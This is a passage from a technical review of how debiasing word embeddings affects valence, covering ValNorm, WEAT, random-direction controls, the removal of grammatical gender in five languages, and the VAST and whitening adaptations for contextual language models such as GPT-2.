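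The similarity tests have the same problem, and can miss even a large change in pleasantness. In *A General Framework for Implicit and Explicit Debiasing*, Lauscher, Glavaš and colleagues (2019) treated the preference for flowers over insects as a bias to remove. They took the differences between flower-like and insect-like words, found the main direction among them, and subtracted it from a fastText embedding. The WEAT effect size for flowers and insects fell from 1.67 to 0.08, so a pleasantness difference that almost everyone agrees on had nearly disappeared. Yet the correlation with human ratings fell only from 0.382 to 0.381 on SimLex and from 0.730 to 0.729 on WordSim.

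ValNorm measures pleasantness directly, so it would have been more likely to detect the change. It might still have missed the change, because a direction from insects to flowers also separates animals from plants, and most words on Bellezza's list name neither.

An extreme case comes from another method in the same paper. One of its steps rotates the whole embedding. A rotation preserves every angle, so the rotated vectors would have exactly the same ValNorm score as the originals, and exactly the same biases, as Lauscher and colleagues point out. (The method then averages the rotated vectors with the originals, which does change the angles.)

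### Two controls

A pass would mean more if the tester also knew what other removals do to the score. One control is to remove random directions. Dev, Li and colleagues used it for a measure of bias, in *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (2019). They built about two million sentence pairs such as "The accountant ate a bagel" and "The man ate a bagel", and trained systems to judge whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer is always "neither", so a low probability for that answer suggests a bias about occupations. They then removed the direction from "he" to "she" from the vectors and, for comparison, random directions. The table gives the average probability of the right answer for GloVe and for two language models, ELMo and BERT:

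| | Original | Gender direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.387 | 0.480 | 0.362 |
| ELMo, all layers | 0.417 | 0.423 | 0.428 |
| BERT, during training and testing | 0.421 | 0.516 | 0.338 |

In GloVe, removing the gender direction helped and removing random directions did not, so the improvement was related to gender. In ELMo, removing a random direction did as well as removing the gender direction, and Dev and colleagues concluded that the method was ineffective there. Without this control, the slight rise to 0.423 could have been mistaken for a small success. Dev and colleagues describe the effect of removing random directions in BERT as negligible, which is hard to reconcile with a fall from 0.421 to 0.338. Removing random directions is evidently not always harmless, which is another reason to measure its effect.

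The same control would take little computation for ValNorm. One could remove each of a thousand random directions separately from the original embedding, compute the scores, and see where the score after removing the gender direction ranks among them. Based on the geometry, each removal would probably change the score by about 0.001 or 0.002, but this is only a prediction.

Directions drawn evenly from all 300 dimensions may be too lenient a comparison, since embeddings vary little along many of them. Differences between randomly chosen words would be more like "she" minus "he". Dev and Phillips made sets of such differences to measure how far the pattern in their gender pairs exceeded chance.

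The other control is to remove valence itself. If the score stayed high, a high score after removing gender would not be evidence that the embedding had kept its semantic quality. A suitable direction should be easy to estimate from rated words. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) estimated valence directions in English, Polish and French embeddings and found them very similar across languages, especially between English and Polish. If the estimated direction had a cosine of 0.9 with the axis from the unpleasant to the pleasant anchors, its share *f* would be about 0.81 in an evenly spread embedding. By the formula, a ValNorm score of 0.87 would then fall to 0.38. The actual fall should be larger, because this direction contains more valence and less noise than the rest of the axis.

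The words used to estimate the direction should be neither anchors nor target words. The control fails if it uses the anchors' own axis, because removing that axis brings *D* close to zero for every word, and the correlation then depends on tiny leftovers from rescaling the vectors. Weakening the axis is no better as a test. Halving every vector's component along it, for example, would shrink each word's *D* to about a quarter. Multiplying every *D* by the same factor doesn't change a correlation, so the ValNorm score would hardly move, even though "loyal" and "hatred" had moved much closer together in valence.

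Both controls are needed to interpret a pass. Suppose that removing a random direction changes the score by up to 0.002, removing the valence direction brings it below 0.4, and removing the gender direction changes it by 0.001. Then the gender direction contains no more of the valence signal than a random direction does.

### When a fall is a false alarm

The check assumes that the unwanted association is separate from the valence of ordinary words. This is a fair assumption for gender stereotypes about occupations, but many social biases are themselves associations with pleasantness. *DEBIE* (Friedrich, Lauscher and colleagues, 2021) lists ten WEATs for its debiasing software, and six of them use pleasant and unpleasant words as anchors. Of these six, three compare European-American with African-American names, and one compares the names of younger and older people. The three gender tests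 use other anchors, such as words for careers and families. Sunipa Dev's dissertation, *The Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2020), gives the association of races with "good versus bad" as an example of an invalid association that embeddings pick up from text.

The formula for *D* shows why removing such a bias by subtraction must affect the measurement of valence. The race test compares the average *D* of two groups of names. Subtracting a direction *g* changes the difference between the groups by the gap between their average components along *g*, multiplied by the anchor gap. If the anchor gap is zero, the prejudice does not change. Any direction whose removal reduces the prejudice must therefore separate pleasant from unpleasant anchors, and the ValNorm score can change only under the same condition.

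Dev and Phillips, for example, defined a race direction from names alone, by subtracting the average vector of one group of names from that of the other, and tested it on names they had held back. Removing the direction cut the WEAT effect size for European-American and African-American names from 1.803 to 0.425, even though they had used no pleasant or unpleasant words to define it. For Hispanic names, the effect size fell from 1.461 to 0.480. They found "drugs" and "illegal" among the words close to the Hispanic direction. Removing that direction would probably make these words look less unpleasant, and ValNorm would count that as an error, because raters find drugs unpleasant no matter who is associated with them.

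The conflict can be small because names lie much farther than most ordinary words along a direction made from names. Suppose the two groups of names are 0.50 apart along *g* and the anchor gap is 0.04. Removing *g* changes the difference between the groups by 0.02, which could be all of the prejudice. A word like "sunrise", with a component of perhaps 0.05, changes by 0.002, compared with a typical *D* of 0.15 for a pleasant word. Subtracting one direction can thus remove a strong prejudice with little effect on general valence, so a marked fall in the ValNorm score would still deserve a closer look.

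False alarms are a greater risk when the debiasing method itself uses pleasant and unpleasant words, as DebiasNet does. DebiasNet, part of Lauscher and colleagues' DebIE framework, trains a neural network on triples of words, for example a flower, an insect and a pleasant or unpleasant word. The training penalises any difference between the flower's and the insect's distances from the third word. A second penalty keeps vectors close to their original positions, because the first alone would destroy useful meaning. The trained network then transforms the whole vocabulary, including ValNorm's anchors and target words. If it were trained on two groups of names instead of flowers and insects, it would change which words lie near those ValNorm uses to measure valence, and a changed score would partly reflect the intended debiasing.

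DebiasNet also makes embeddings worse at capturing word similarity in general. In the flower test, it lowered fastText's WordSim correlation from 0.730 to 0.686. Removing a gender bias, with male and female words as the reference, lowered it more, from 0.738 to 0.651. A lower ValNorm score after DebiasNet could therefore reflect lost meaning, a removed attitude or both. Changes in individual word scores would help to distinguish these causes. Losses concentrated in words close to the group in question, like "drugs", are probably a side effect of removing the attitude, but if the scores for "sunrise" and "vomit" have drifted too, the embedding has lost meaning it should have kept.

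The software that Friedrich and colleagues released under the same name leaves out DebiasNet but includes two other methods from the framework. Both methods use only the two groups of target terms and discard any pleasant and unpleasant words the user supplies. This avoids the direct form of the problem, but a direction built from names can still contain valence, as the race example shows.

One could avoid the conflict by first removing valence from the bias direction. This could be a sensible precaution for stereotypes about occupations, but it would also preserve prejudice against names. *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019) does something similar for two kinds of gender. It subtracts the grammatical gender component from the direction for male and female meaning, which makes the two directions perpendicular. Doing the same with the anchors' axis would make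 the anchor gap zero and preserve the valence of ordinary words, so the ValNorm score would stay almost unchanged by construction.

### One direction, many directions or new vectors

Methods that subtract one direction differ mainly in how they find it and which words they change. Bolukbasi and colleagues find it from matched pairs of words, and change only neutral words and the equalized pairs. Dev and Phillips subtract the direction from every word, so they don't need a list of neutral words. Lauscher and colleagues need neither that list nor matched pairs. They find the direction from the differences between every word in one group and every word in the other.

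These choices can affect the score more than removing the dimension does. In Dev and Phillips's comparison on Wikipedia vectors, subtracting the gender direction from all words lowered the WordSim score from 0.637 to 0.627, while the procedure of Bolukbasi and colleagues lowered it to 0.537. Most of the larger drop must come from the procedure's other features, such as equalizing pairs or treating some words differently from the rest.

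Removing one direction often leaves some of the bias in place. *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), by Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg, reports that Bolukbasi and colleagues' method removes the gender direction perfectly from neutral words, but that words with a male or female bias still cluster together. *A Causal Inference Method for Reducing Gender Bias in Word Embedding Relations* (2019) gives the example of "dancer" and "nurse", which stay close to each other after the subtraction. Some later methods therefore train a classifier to predict gender from the vectors, remove the direction it uses, and repeat the process on the remaining vectors until a new classifier can no longer predict gender.

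Each removal takes a further share of the embedding. If the removed directions were arbitrary ones in an evenly spread embedding of 300 dimensions, a ValNorm score of 0.87 would fall as follows:

| Directions removed | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.869 |
| 10 | 0.855 |
| 30 | 0.825 |
| 100 | 0.710 |

A high ValNorm score after removing thirty directions is much better evidence that debiasing preserved semantic quality than a high score after removing one, because removing thirty could have lowered the score substantially. The fair control is to remove thirty random directions instead.

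Some methods reduce bias by retraining the vectors instead of editing finished vectors. GN-GloVe, a variant of GloVe, adds debiasing constraints to the training and concentrates gender in one coordinate, which users can later drop. Dev and Phillips randomly swapped words like "he" and "she" in Wikipedia's text, using a list of 75 pairs, and trained new vectors on the result. Gonen and colleagues neutralised the grammatical gender of the words surrounding each noun during training. This worked where debiasing finished vectors had failed, but it required careful use of a program that analyses word forms in the language being studied.

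The formula for the new cosine doesn't apply to retrained vectors, because retraining may change every component of every word's vector. Two training runs on identical text also give somewhat different vectors, so a difference in ValNorm scores reflects both debiasing and chance. As a control, one can retrain several times on the unaltered text with different random seeds and measure how much the score varies. Random differences also make the test less sensitive, because the word scores from the old and new vectors agree less closely.

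## Results before and after debiasing

One of the seven English embeddings that Toney and Caliskan tested, ConceptNet Numberbatch, was already debiased. It combines ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, with word2vec and GloVe vectors and film subtitles, and its makers adjusted it to reduce prejudice about ethnicity, religion and gender. It scored 0.86 on Bellezza's list. Toney and Caliskan take this as a sign that embeddings keep valence information when social biases are reduced, and that valence and social biases are independent.

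Numberbatch's score alone does not show how debiasing affected its semantic quality, because there was no unadjusted version to compare it with. The other six embeddings are no substitute, since they come from different texts and methods. Numberbatch does better than word2vec and GloVe on some similarity tests, such as RareWord. If its extra sources help with valence too, the unadjusted version might have scored 0.90, and the adjustment would have lowered the score by 0.04. The unadjusted version might equally have scored 0.86 or less. The result does show that an embedding with reduced biases can order words by pleasantness about as well as ordinary embeddings do, which is useful to someone choosing an embedding.

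### Removing grammatical gender from five languages

In *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings of Gendered Languages* (2022), Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan altered fastText vectors for French, German, Italian, Polish and Spanish, and ran ValNorm on each embedding before and after the change.

The debiasing targeted grammatical gender rather than gender stereotypes. The Spanish word "luna" (moon) is feminine, so it appears with the article "la" and with feminine adjectives, as words for women do. An embedding learned from neighbouring words therefore places feminine nouns closer to "mother" and masculine nouns closer to "father", whatever the nouns mean, and a test for gender stereotypes in that embedding partly measures grammar. For example, "fuerza" (strength) is stereotypically a male trait but grammatically feminine, and its SC-WEAT score against female and male anchor words was 1.0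 towards female.

To find the grammatical gender signal, they needed nouns whose gender is only grammatical. They took feminine and masculine nouns from Universal Dependencies, a collection of grammatically annotated texts, and removed nouns for living beings, whose grammatical gender usually matches their sex. They then trained a linear support vector classifier on 6,000 of the remaining nouns. This classifier finds the flat boundary that leaves the widest margin between two groups of points. The direction perpendicular to the boundary best separates feminine from masculine nouns, and they subtracted it from every vector using Bolukbasi and colleagues' formula.

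One subtraction did not remove all the gender information from the vectors. The first classifier identified the gender of more than 96 per cent of nouns in every language, and a new classifier trained on the altered vectors still averaged about 75 per cent. Repeated subtraction, over about 15 rounds, reduced accuracy to around 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing between two classes.

A second measure suggests that the removal was less complete. This measure is a WEAT on inanimate nouns with similar meanings and opposite grammatical genders, such as the Italian "molecola" (molecule, feminine) and "atomo" (atom, masculine), with words like "mother" and "father" as anchors. The effect size fell from 1.82 to 0.40 in French, from 1.55 to 0.30 in German and from 1.79 to 0.58 in Italian, but only from 1.85 to 1.34 in Polish and from 1.83 to 1.23 in Spanish.

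An effect of 1.34 is still large. If the nouns' scores are roughly normally distributed, a cut-off between the "mother" side and the "father" side would sort about 82 per cent of these Polish nouns by gender. This is hard to reconcile with a classifier that does no better than chance, though the two tests used different nouns. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan suspect they only partly removed the signal in Polish and Spanish. Polish also has a neuter gender and a separate set of genders in the plural, which a two-way classifier ignores.

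### The scores

The researchers tested the altered embeddings with ValNorm, two sets of analogies, and two WEATs. One set of analogies covered family relations ("man is to woman as nephew is to niece") and the other covered capital cities. The family set matters because removing grammatical gender could also erase the real difference between a nephew and a niece. The WEATs were the two whose results almost everyone would expect, flowers against insects and musical instruments against weapons.

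| | Words in ValNorm | ValNorm score | Analogies solved | Flowers and insects | Instruments and weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 354 | 0.82 → 0.83 | 62% → 62% | 1.38 → 1.44 | 1.40 → 1.45 |
| German | 370 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 67% → 68% | 1.58 → 1.62 | 1.63 → 1.67 |
| Italian | 374 | 0.82 → 0.82 | 72% → 73% | 1.56 → 1.61 | 1.42 → 1.37 |
| Polish | 365 | 0.66 → 0.71 | 54% → 57% | 1.00 → 1.34 | 0.71 → 1.19 |
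| Spanish | 381 | 0.81 → 0.82 | 82% → 82% | 1.67 → 1.60 | 1.08 → 1.12 |

No ValNorm score or analogy result fell. This is better evidence that debiasing preserved semantic quality than the same result would be after removing a single direction, which would hardly change the score. By the formula for arbitrary directions, removing 15 of 300 should lower a score of 0.82 to about 0.80, and a comparison on the same 350 or so words could detect that drop. The 0.80 is an estimate, however, because the study has no control with random directions.

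Measured gender stereotypes rose at the same time. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan ran two stereotype tests in each language. One links men with science and women with the humanities, and the other links boys' names with careers and girls' names with family:

| | Science and humanities | Career and family |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.30 → 0.43 | 0.77 → 1.14 |
| German | 0.50 → 0.69 | 0.85 → 0.91 |
| Italian | −0.01 → 0.35 | 0.75 → 0.91 |
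| Polish | −0.26 → −0.07 | 0.59 → 0.91 |
| Spanish | −0.32 → 0.04 | 1.31 → 1.52 |

After debiasing, all ten effects moved in the stereotypical direction, by 0.24 on average. Names of sciences are mostly feminine in these languages ("la química", "la física"), while the humanities lists include more masculine nouns, such as the Spanish "baile" (dancing) and "dibujo" (drawing). Grammatical gender had therefore strengthened the association between science and women, which hid part of the stereotype. Eight of the ten debiased results agreed in direction with Implicit Association Tests taken by people in the same countries or languages. The evidence on science is still limited, since only the German effect was statistically significant.

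An ordinary debiasing study aims to reduce a stereotype without changing the ValNorm score. Here, the aim was to reveal the stereotype by removing grammatical gender. The ValNorm scores make it less plausible that the 15 rounds of subtraction scrambled the vectors and produced the new effects by accident. They are weak evidence of how removing a stereotype would affect meaning, because a stereotype may be tied to different associations than grammatical gender is.

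### Is the improvement more than chance?

Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan conclude that debiasing slightly improved the meaning of the words, most clearly in Polish, rather than only preserving it. They also count the ValNorm gains of 0.01 in French and Spanish as improvements, but they report no significance test for changes in ValNorm scores.

The test by Meng, Rosenthal and Rubin, which suits two scores from the same words and ratings, needs *c*, the correlation between the word valence scores before and after the removal. After Fisher's transformation of the two ValNorm scores, it computes

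$$Z = (z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}})\,\sqrt{\frac{n-3}{2(1-c)\,h}}$$

where *n* is the number of words and *h* is a correction for the size of the two scores:

$$h = \frac{1 - u\,m}{1 - m}, \qquad u = \frac{1-c}{2(1-m)}$$

Here *m* is the average of the two squared scores, and *u* is capped at 1. A *Z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

For Polish, 0.66 and 0.71 become 0.793 and 0.887, a difference of 0.094. The average of the squares is 0.470. The paper does not report *c*, so it has to be assumed. With a *c* of 0.95, *h* is 1.84 and

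$$Z = 0.094 \times \sqrt{\frac{362}{2 \times 0.05 \times 1.84}} \approx 4.2$$

The same calculation for French gives 1.1. The next table shows how much depends on the assumption:

| Assumed correlation between word scores | *Z* for Polish | *Z* for French | *Z* for Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.90 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.98 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

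The Polish gain is significant for any *c* above about 0.75, but the French and Spanish gains would be significant only if *c* were almost 0.99. Such a high value is possible, since the embeddings lost only 15 of 300 directions. However, the reported scores are rounded, so a change from 0.82 to 0.83 could really be anything from almost 0 to almost 0.02. The French and Spanish results are therefore best read as unchanged. Anyone with the word scores could compute *c* in a few minutes and determine whether the gains are significant.

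### Is it an improvement in meaning?

A significant *Z* means that the Polish gain would probably recur with other words of the same kind, given the same vectors and anchors. It doesn't show that the vectors represent meaning better, because the gain could also come from a difference in grammatical gender between the pleasant and unpleasant anchors. The figures below are counts by gender from the lists that Toney and Caliskan published for Polish, Spanish and German, which the 2022 study reused. They include Polish and Spanish adjectives that appear in their masculine form, and leave out neuter nouns, plurals and words without gender.

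| | Pleasant anchors: masculine, feminine | Unpleasant anchors: masculine, feminine | Change in ValNorm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 15, 6 | 10, 9 | +0.05 |
| Spanish | 15, 5 | 13, 10 | +0.01 |
| German | 8, 7 | 10, 8 | 0.00 |

In Polish, the pleasant anchors are mostly masculine and the unpleasant ones are almost evenly divided. Before debiasing, a masculine word such as "nóż" (knife) would therefore have scored slightly too high in pleasantness, and a feminine word such as "róża" (rose) slightly too low. In German, the lists are nearly balanced, so there was little to correct and the score stayed the same.

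The same flaw would affect the two WEATs, which use the same anchors. Undeserved bonuses and penalties add scatter to the scores of flowers, insects, instruments and weapons, which reduces the effect size. The weapons on the Polish list are also more often masculine than the instruments, so they would have scored as slightly too pleasant. This fits the large rise for instruments and weapons, from 0.71 to 1.19. The three Polish gains that involve pleasantness may have one cause, so they shouldn't count as three separate pieces of evidence.

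The anchors can't be the whole explanation. The Spanish lists are about as lopsided as the Polish ones, but the Spanish score rose by only 0.01. Polish also kept more of its gender signal than any other language on the test with "mother" and "father". If removing grammatical gender improved the score, French and Italian should have gained more, because they lost more of it. Scoring the Polish embedding before and after the removal, with equal numbers of masculine and feminine anchors on each side, would show how much of the gain comes from the anchor list.

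The analogies provide more independent support, because they use no pleasant or unpleasant words. In Polish, the score rose from 54 to 57 per cent, or roughly 28 more correct answers out of 926. But the questions overlap heavily, since the full English set has 1,012 questions made from only 46 word pairs, 23 about family and 23 about capitals, with each pair matched against the 22 others in its set. Improving the positions of a few words could therefore correct dozens of answers. The one-point gains in German and Italian, about ten and eight questions respectively, are too small to interpret.

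When Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan repeated the removal on word2vec vectors, the classifier reached chance in fewer rounds, but semantic quality decreased slightly, which counts against a general improvement. The word2vec vectors have 100 dimensions and the fastText vectors have 300, so each direction removed from word2vec is a larger share of the embedding. FastText also learns from pieces of words, and in many languages the ending of a noun marks its gender, so its vectors may contain more purely grammatical information that can be removed without reducing semantic quality. The two sets of vectors were also trained on different text, and Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan rightly decline to compare the methods directly.

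### The Polish starting point

The Polish score before the removal is unexpectedly low. It is 0.66 in the 2022 study, whereas Toney and Caliskan reported 0.79 for Polish fastText vectors in 2021. This difference of 0.13 is more than twice the gain of 0.05 after the removal. The 2022 paper does not discuss the difference, although Caliskan worked on both studies.

Both papers report using 300-dimensional fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia and web pages, the same Polish ratings and the same translated anchors. The English score is 0.87 in both. The German and Spanish scores are each 0.02 lower in the second paper, with unchanged numbers of words, so the procedure may have changed for those languages too. The 2022 study dropped repeated translations and entries of more than one word from its word lists. This could affect the German anchors, which include "glücklich" twice and "das Gefängnis",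 but the Polish anchors contain no such entries.

The number of Polish target words also fell, from 375 to 365, but ten words are too few to explain a change this large. Even if all ten were extreme words that the embedding placed perfectly, two standard deviations from the average in both the ratings and the scores, adding them back would raise the correlation only from 0.66 to about 0.69.

Before the removal, Polish had the weakest effect of the five languages in the WEATs for flowers and insects (1.00; next lowest 1.38) and for instruments and weapons (0.71; next lowest 1.08). These tests use the vectors and the anchors but no human ratings, so a mistake in the Polish ratings, such as misaligned rows, would have lowered the ValNorm score but not affected the WEATs. Since the ValNorm score and both WEAT effects are low, the problem is more likely in the anchors or the vectors, such as anchors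 that matched no entry or a different vector file. The evidence doesn't show which, but running the code that accompanies the two papers on the same files should reveal the cause.

Until someone does, the Polish gain is weak evidence that removing grammatical gender improves meaning. If the original vectors should score 0.79, the altered ones still fall short at 0.71, and the removal may have partly compensated for a fault elsewhere. The claim that the removal preserves meaning is less affected, because it rests on all five languages, and four of them started from scores close to those of other embeddings.

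### How other debiasing studies check for damage

Most checks in the debiasing papers discussed so far test similarity and analogy. Bolukbasi and colleagues set this pattern in 2016 by testing their embedding on analogies and on two lists of word pairs, an older one by Rubenstein and Goodenough and the larger WordSim. They also tested a gentler version of their method, which applies a single transformation to all the vectors. The transformation is chosen to shrink the gender components of neutral words while keeping the dot products between words close to their original values.

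| | Rubenstein and Goodenough | WordSim | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.3 | 54.5 | 57.0 |
| Gender direction removed, pairs equalized | 62.4 | 54.1 | 57.0 |
| Gentler version | 62.4 | 54.2 | 56.8 |

Debiasing changes no score by more than 0.4 points. As a rough guide, the drop on WordSim would not be significant in a test for dependent correlations even if the similarities before and after debiasing correlated at 0.99. Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that performance does not degrade, which is fair for these tests. The gentler version of debiasing preserved the scores no better and removed less of the stereotyping that crowd workers could see.

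Yet this reassuring result doesn't carry over to other embeddings. On Dev and Phillips's Wikipedia vectors, the same removal and equalizing procedure lowered the WordSim score by 0.10. The embedding, vocabulary and implementation can all affect how much damage debiasing does, so researchers have to check each use of a method.

ValNorm adds a check for changes in valence, which similarity tests can miss, as they did when Lauscher and colleagues removed the difference in pleasantness between flowers and insects. Anyone using a debiased embedding to measure attitudes, or to tell favourable reviews from hostile ones, needs to know whether debiasing preserved valence. ValNorm also scores each word, so a researcher can see which words changed. A similarity test scores only pairs, so a changed cosine doesn't show which of the two words is responsible.

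The older tests have the advantage of needing no anchor words. Translations of SimLex existed for all five languages in the 2022 study, and Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan used them to find noun pairs for measuring the gender signal. They could also have compared the embedding's similarities with the human ratings in those lists before and after debiasing. Closer agreement in Polish after debiasing would have supported the claim that it improved semantic quality, without depending on the balance of the pleasant and unpleasant words.

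Both kinds of test might miss the loss of a distinction that a particular removal puts at risk. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, built a check for one such distinction. They removed grammatical gender from the vectors that language models compute for Spanish and French words, then checked whether pairs such as "actor" and "actriz" (actress) remained distinct. The endings in these pairs indicate a person's gender, so removing too much would merge the words. They measured how much gender had been removed from almost 6,000 inanimate nouns in each language and how much of the difference remained in 100 pairs of occupations, and combined the two measures in a harmonic mean. This mean is low if either measure is low, so removing everything or nothing gives a poor score. For 0.9 and 0.1, for example,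 the harmonic mean is 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.5.

Xiao and Li's work also casts doubt on an assumption behind the 2022 classifier. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan argue that with thousands of randomly chosen inanimate nouns, the gender direction picks up hardly any meaning. But Xiao and Li point out that inanimate nouns absorb gendered associations from ordinary text. Spanish writers, for instance, link "luna" (moon) with softness and emotion and "sol" (sun) with strength. Choosing nouns at random does not remove such associations if feminine nouns generally differ in meaning from masculine ones. In Spanish they probably do, because many abstract nouns end in "-dad" or "-ción" and are therefore feminine.

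To keep the nouns' meanings out of the gender direction, Xiao and Li placed each noun in ten neutral template sentences, which describe it only as something mentioned or observed, and took the vectors from those. They found that this gave the purest gender direction, and that using the difference between the average masculine and feminine vectors worked better than a trained classifier. This method can't be used with static vectors, because each word has a single vector that mixes all its uses. If the 15 directions removed in 2022 included some abstractness along with the grammar, ValNorm would have detected the loss only to the extent that abstract and concrete words differ in pleasantness.

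## Valence checks for language models with contextual vectors

ValNorm looks up one vector for each rated word, but a language model has no single vector for a word. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, divides a text into tokens (whole words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector of 768 numbers. Twelve layers then revise these vectors in turn, using the tokens earlier in the text. The word "love" therefore has thirteen vectors in a single sentence, counting the starting vector as layer 0, and different ones in another sentence. GPT-2 also splits rarer words into pieces, each with its own vector. Of the 13,915 words on Warriner's list, 8,421 have their own token and the other 5,494 are split.

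Running ValNorm on a language model with contextual vectors requires choosing a sentence to put each word in, a layer to take its vector from and, if the model splits the word, sometimes which piece to use. Even then, the cosine similarities may be misleading because contextual vectors cluster in a narrow part of the space.

### When all vectors point the same way

Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, measured how crowded together the vectors are in several models by sampling 2,000 at random from each. The average cosine between two vectors was 0.06 for word2vec and 0.19 for GloVe. It was far higher in the last layers of three language models, at 0.82 for BERT, 0.95 for RoBERTa (a later variant of BERT) and 0.997 for GPT-2. Researchers call this uneven spread of vectors over the possible directions anisotropy.

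To see when anisotropy matters, suppose that two coordinates encode a word's meaning and a third encodes something else, such as its position in the sentence. In the first two coordinates, the target word is (1, 0), the pleasant anchor is (0.8, 0.6) and the unpleasant anchor is (−0.8, 0.6).

| Third coordinate of target, pleasant anchor, unpleasant anchor | Cosine with pleasant anchor | Cosine with unpleasant anchor |
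|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.800 | −0.800 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 0.992 | 0.931 |
| 5, 2, 8 | 0.947 | 0.954 |

In the second row, all three words have the same large component, which changes every cosine *c* to (*c* + 25)/26. This doesn't harm ValNorm, because a word's SC-WEAT score stays the same when all its cosines shift and shrink in the same way. In the third row, the large component differs from word to word, and the target now appears closer to the unpleasant anchor, although the coordinates that carry meaning haven't changed. The damage therefore comes from large components that vary for reasons unrelated to meaning, not from high cosines alone.

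### VAST, the first adaptation

Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *VAST*, made the first version of ValNorm designed for contextual vectors, the Valence-Assessing Semantics Test. VAST keeps the fifty anchor words, the SC-WEAT score and the Pearson correlation with human ratings. It adds four kinds of context:

| Context | Sentence in which the word stands |
|---|---|
| Random | A sentence from the discussion site Reddit that contains the word |
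| Neutral | "This is" followed by the word |
| Matching | One of five templates chosen by the word's human rating, from "It is very unpleasant to think of" to "It is very pleasant to think of" |
| Clashing | The opposite template, except that words with middling ratings keep theirs |

The anchors appear in the same kind of context as the target words, except in the clashing setting, where the anchors stay in matching sentences. A layer's vectors mainly reflect the word itself if its scores are similar in all four settings, and have taken on meaning from the context if the scores diverge.

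With Bellezza's list, the random, neutral and clashing scores for GPT-2 came within 0.01 of one another in layer 8. They diverged in the layers above:

| | Random | Neutral | Matching | Clashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 11 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Layer 12, the last | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Layer 12, eight directions removed | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.54 |

The drop to 0.55 in layer 11 fits the idea that a pleasant word after "It is very unpleasant to think of" takes on some of the unpleasantness. Context cannot explain the collapse in layer 12, because the matching and neutral scores fell too. Wolfe and Caliskan traced it to eight of the 768 numbers in each vector. In that layer, those eight make up more than 80 per cent of the vector's length.

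Their remedy, taken from earlier work on static vectors, is to subtract the average vector and then remove the directions along which the vectors vary most. Each removal uses the same subtraction as debiasing. In the example above, it would delete the third coordinate and bring back the first row. In GPT-2's last layer, removing eight such directions raised the neutral score from 0.32 to 0.76.

The removed directions are useful to the model. Wolfe and Caliskan found that they predicted whether a sentence was grammatical as well as the complete vectors did. The eight directions taken from one word's vector were also slightly better than the rest of the vector at predicting whether the next word was a noun. Removing them is a way to measure word meaning and would not improve the model.

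GPT-2 scored highest at layer 8 with two directions removed, reaching 0.87 in neutral contexts and 0.90 in matching ones. Wolfe and Caliskan point out that 0.90 beats ValNorm's best result for static vectors, 0.88. But the matching contexts reveal the human rating, which determines whether the sentence includes the word "pleasant" or "unpleasant". The neutral score is the fair comparison, and it is about equal to the static one. Even the neutral score is slightly inflated, since they picked layer 8 for its high scores. A larger model, GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters, reached 0.89 in neutral contexts.

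For words split into several pieces, VAST can use the first piece's vector, the last piece's, the average, or the largest value at each position. The last piece worked best in GPT-2, as one would expect, because the model uses only earlier tokens and so only the last piece's vector can reflect the whole word. To compare whole and divided words, Wolfe and Caliskan drew 5,494 of each from Warriner's list. Whole words already scored 0.70 in layer 0, while divided words peaked at 0.46 in layer 8. Wolfe and Caliskan conclude that the model needs several layers to assemble a word from its pieces, but they note that they did not control for frequency. Divided words are rarer, and that alone might make their vectors poorer.

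The choice of layer doesn't carry over to other models. In XLNet, results from different contexts were most similar in layer 4. In RoBERTa, which uses the words on both sides of a given word, the results diverged from the first layer on, so it may have no layer that reflects the word alone.

### Whitening

Removing dominant directions requires a decision about how many to remove, and Wolfe and Caliskan report that some bias results, especially those for names, vary with the number. Ono and colleagues avoid this decision by whitening, which rescales all directions at once. They estimate the average vector *μ* and the covariance matrix Σ from up to 100,000 sample vectors, then replace each vector *x* with

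$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu)$$

In effect, this divides each vector's component along each main direction of variation by the standard deviation along that direction. If the vectors have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another, both become 1, so no direction can dominate the cosines.

Each contextual word vector was the average of the word's last-layer vectors from up to 20 Wikipedia sentences. Whitening lowered the average cosine similarity between GPT-2 word vectors from 0.997 to 0.001. It also raised GPT-2's correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.263 to 0.620 on WordSim and from 0.097 to 0.411 on SimLex. For word2vec, which had little anisotropy to correct, the WordSim correlation fell slightly, from 0.686 to 0.661.

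Ono and colleagues then ran ten WEATs on seven models. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance after whitening and 10 gained it. GPT-2's effect for musical instruments and weapons went from −0.87 to 1.05. The negative value would mean that weapons are more pleasant than instruments, and they reasonably treat it as an artefact because nearly everyone prefers instruments.

By the same standard, though, whitening damaged another model, a version of RoBERTa retrained to spread its vectors more evenly. Its effect for instruments and weapons fell from 1.47 to 0.15. Eight of the 12 results that lost significance were tests of racial bias, and it is hard to know whether whitening corrected these results or erased them. Comparing the vectors with pleasantness ratings before and after whitening would help, but Ono and colleagues did not do this.

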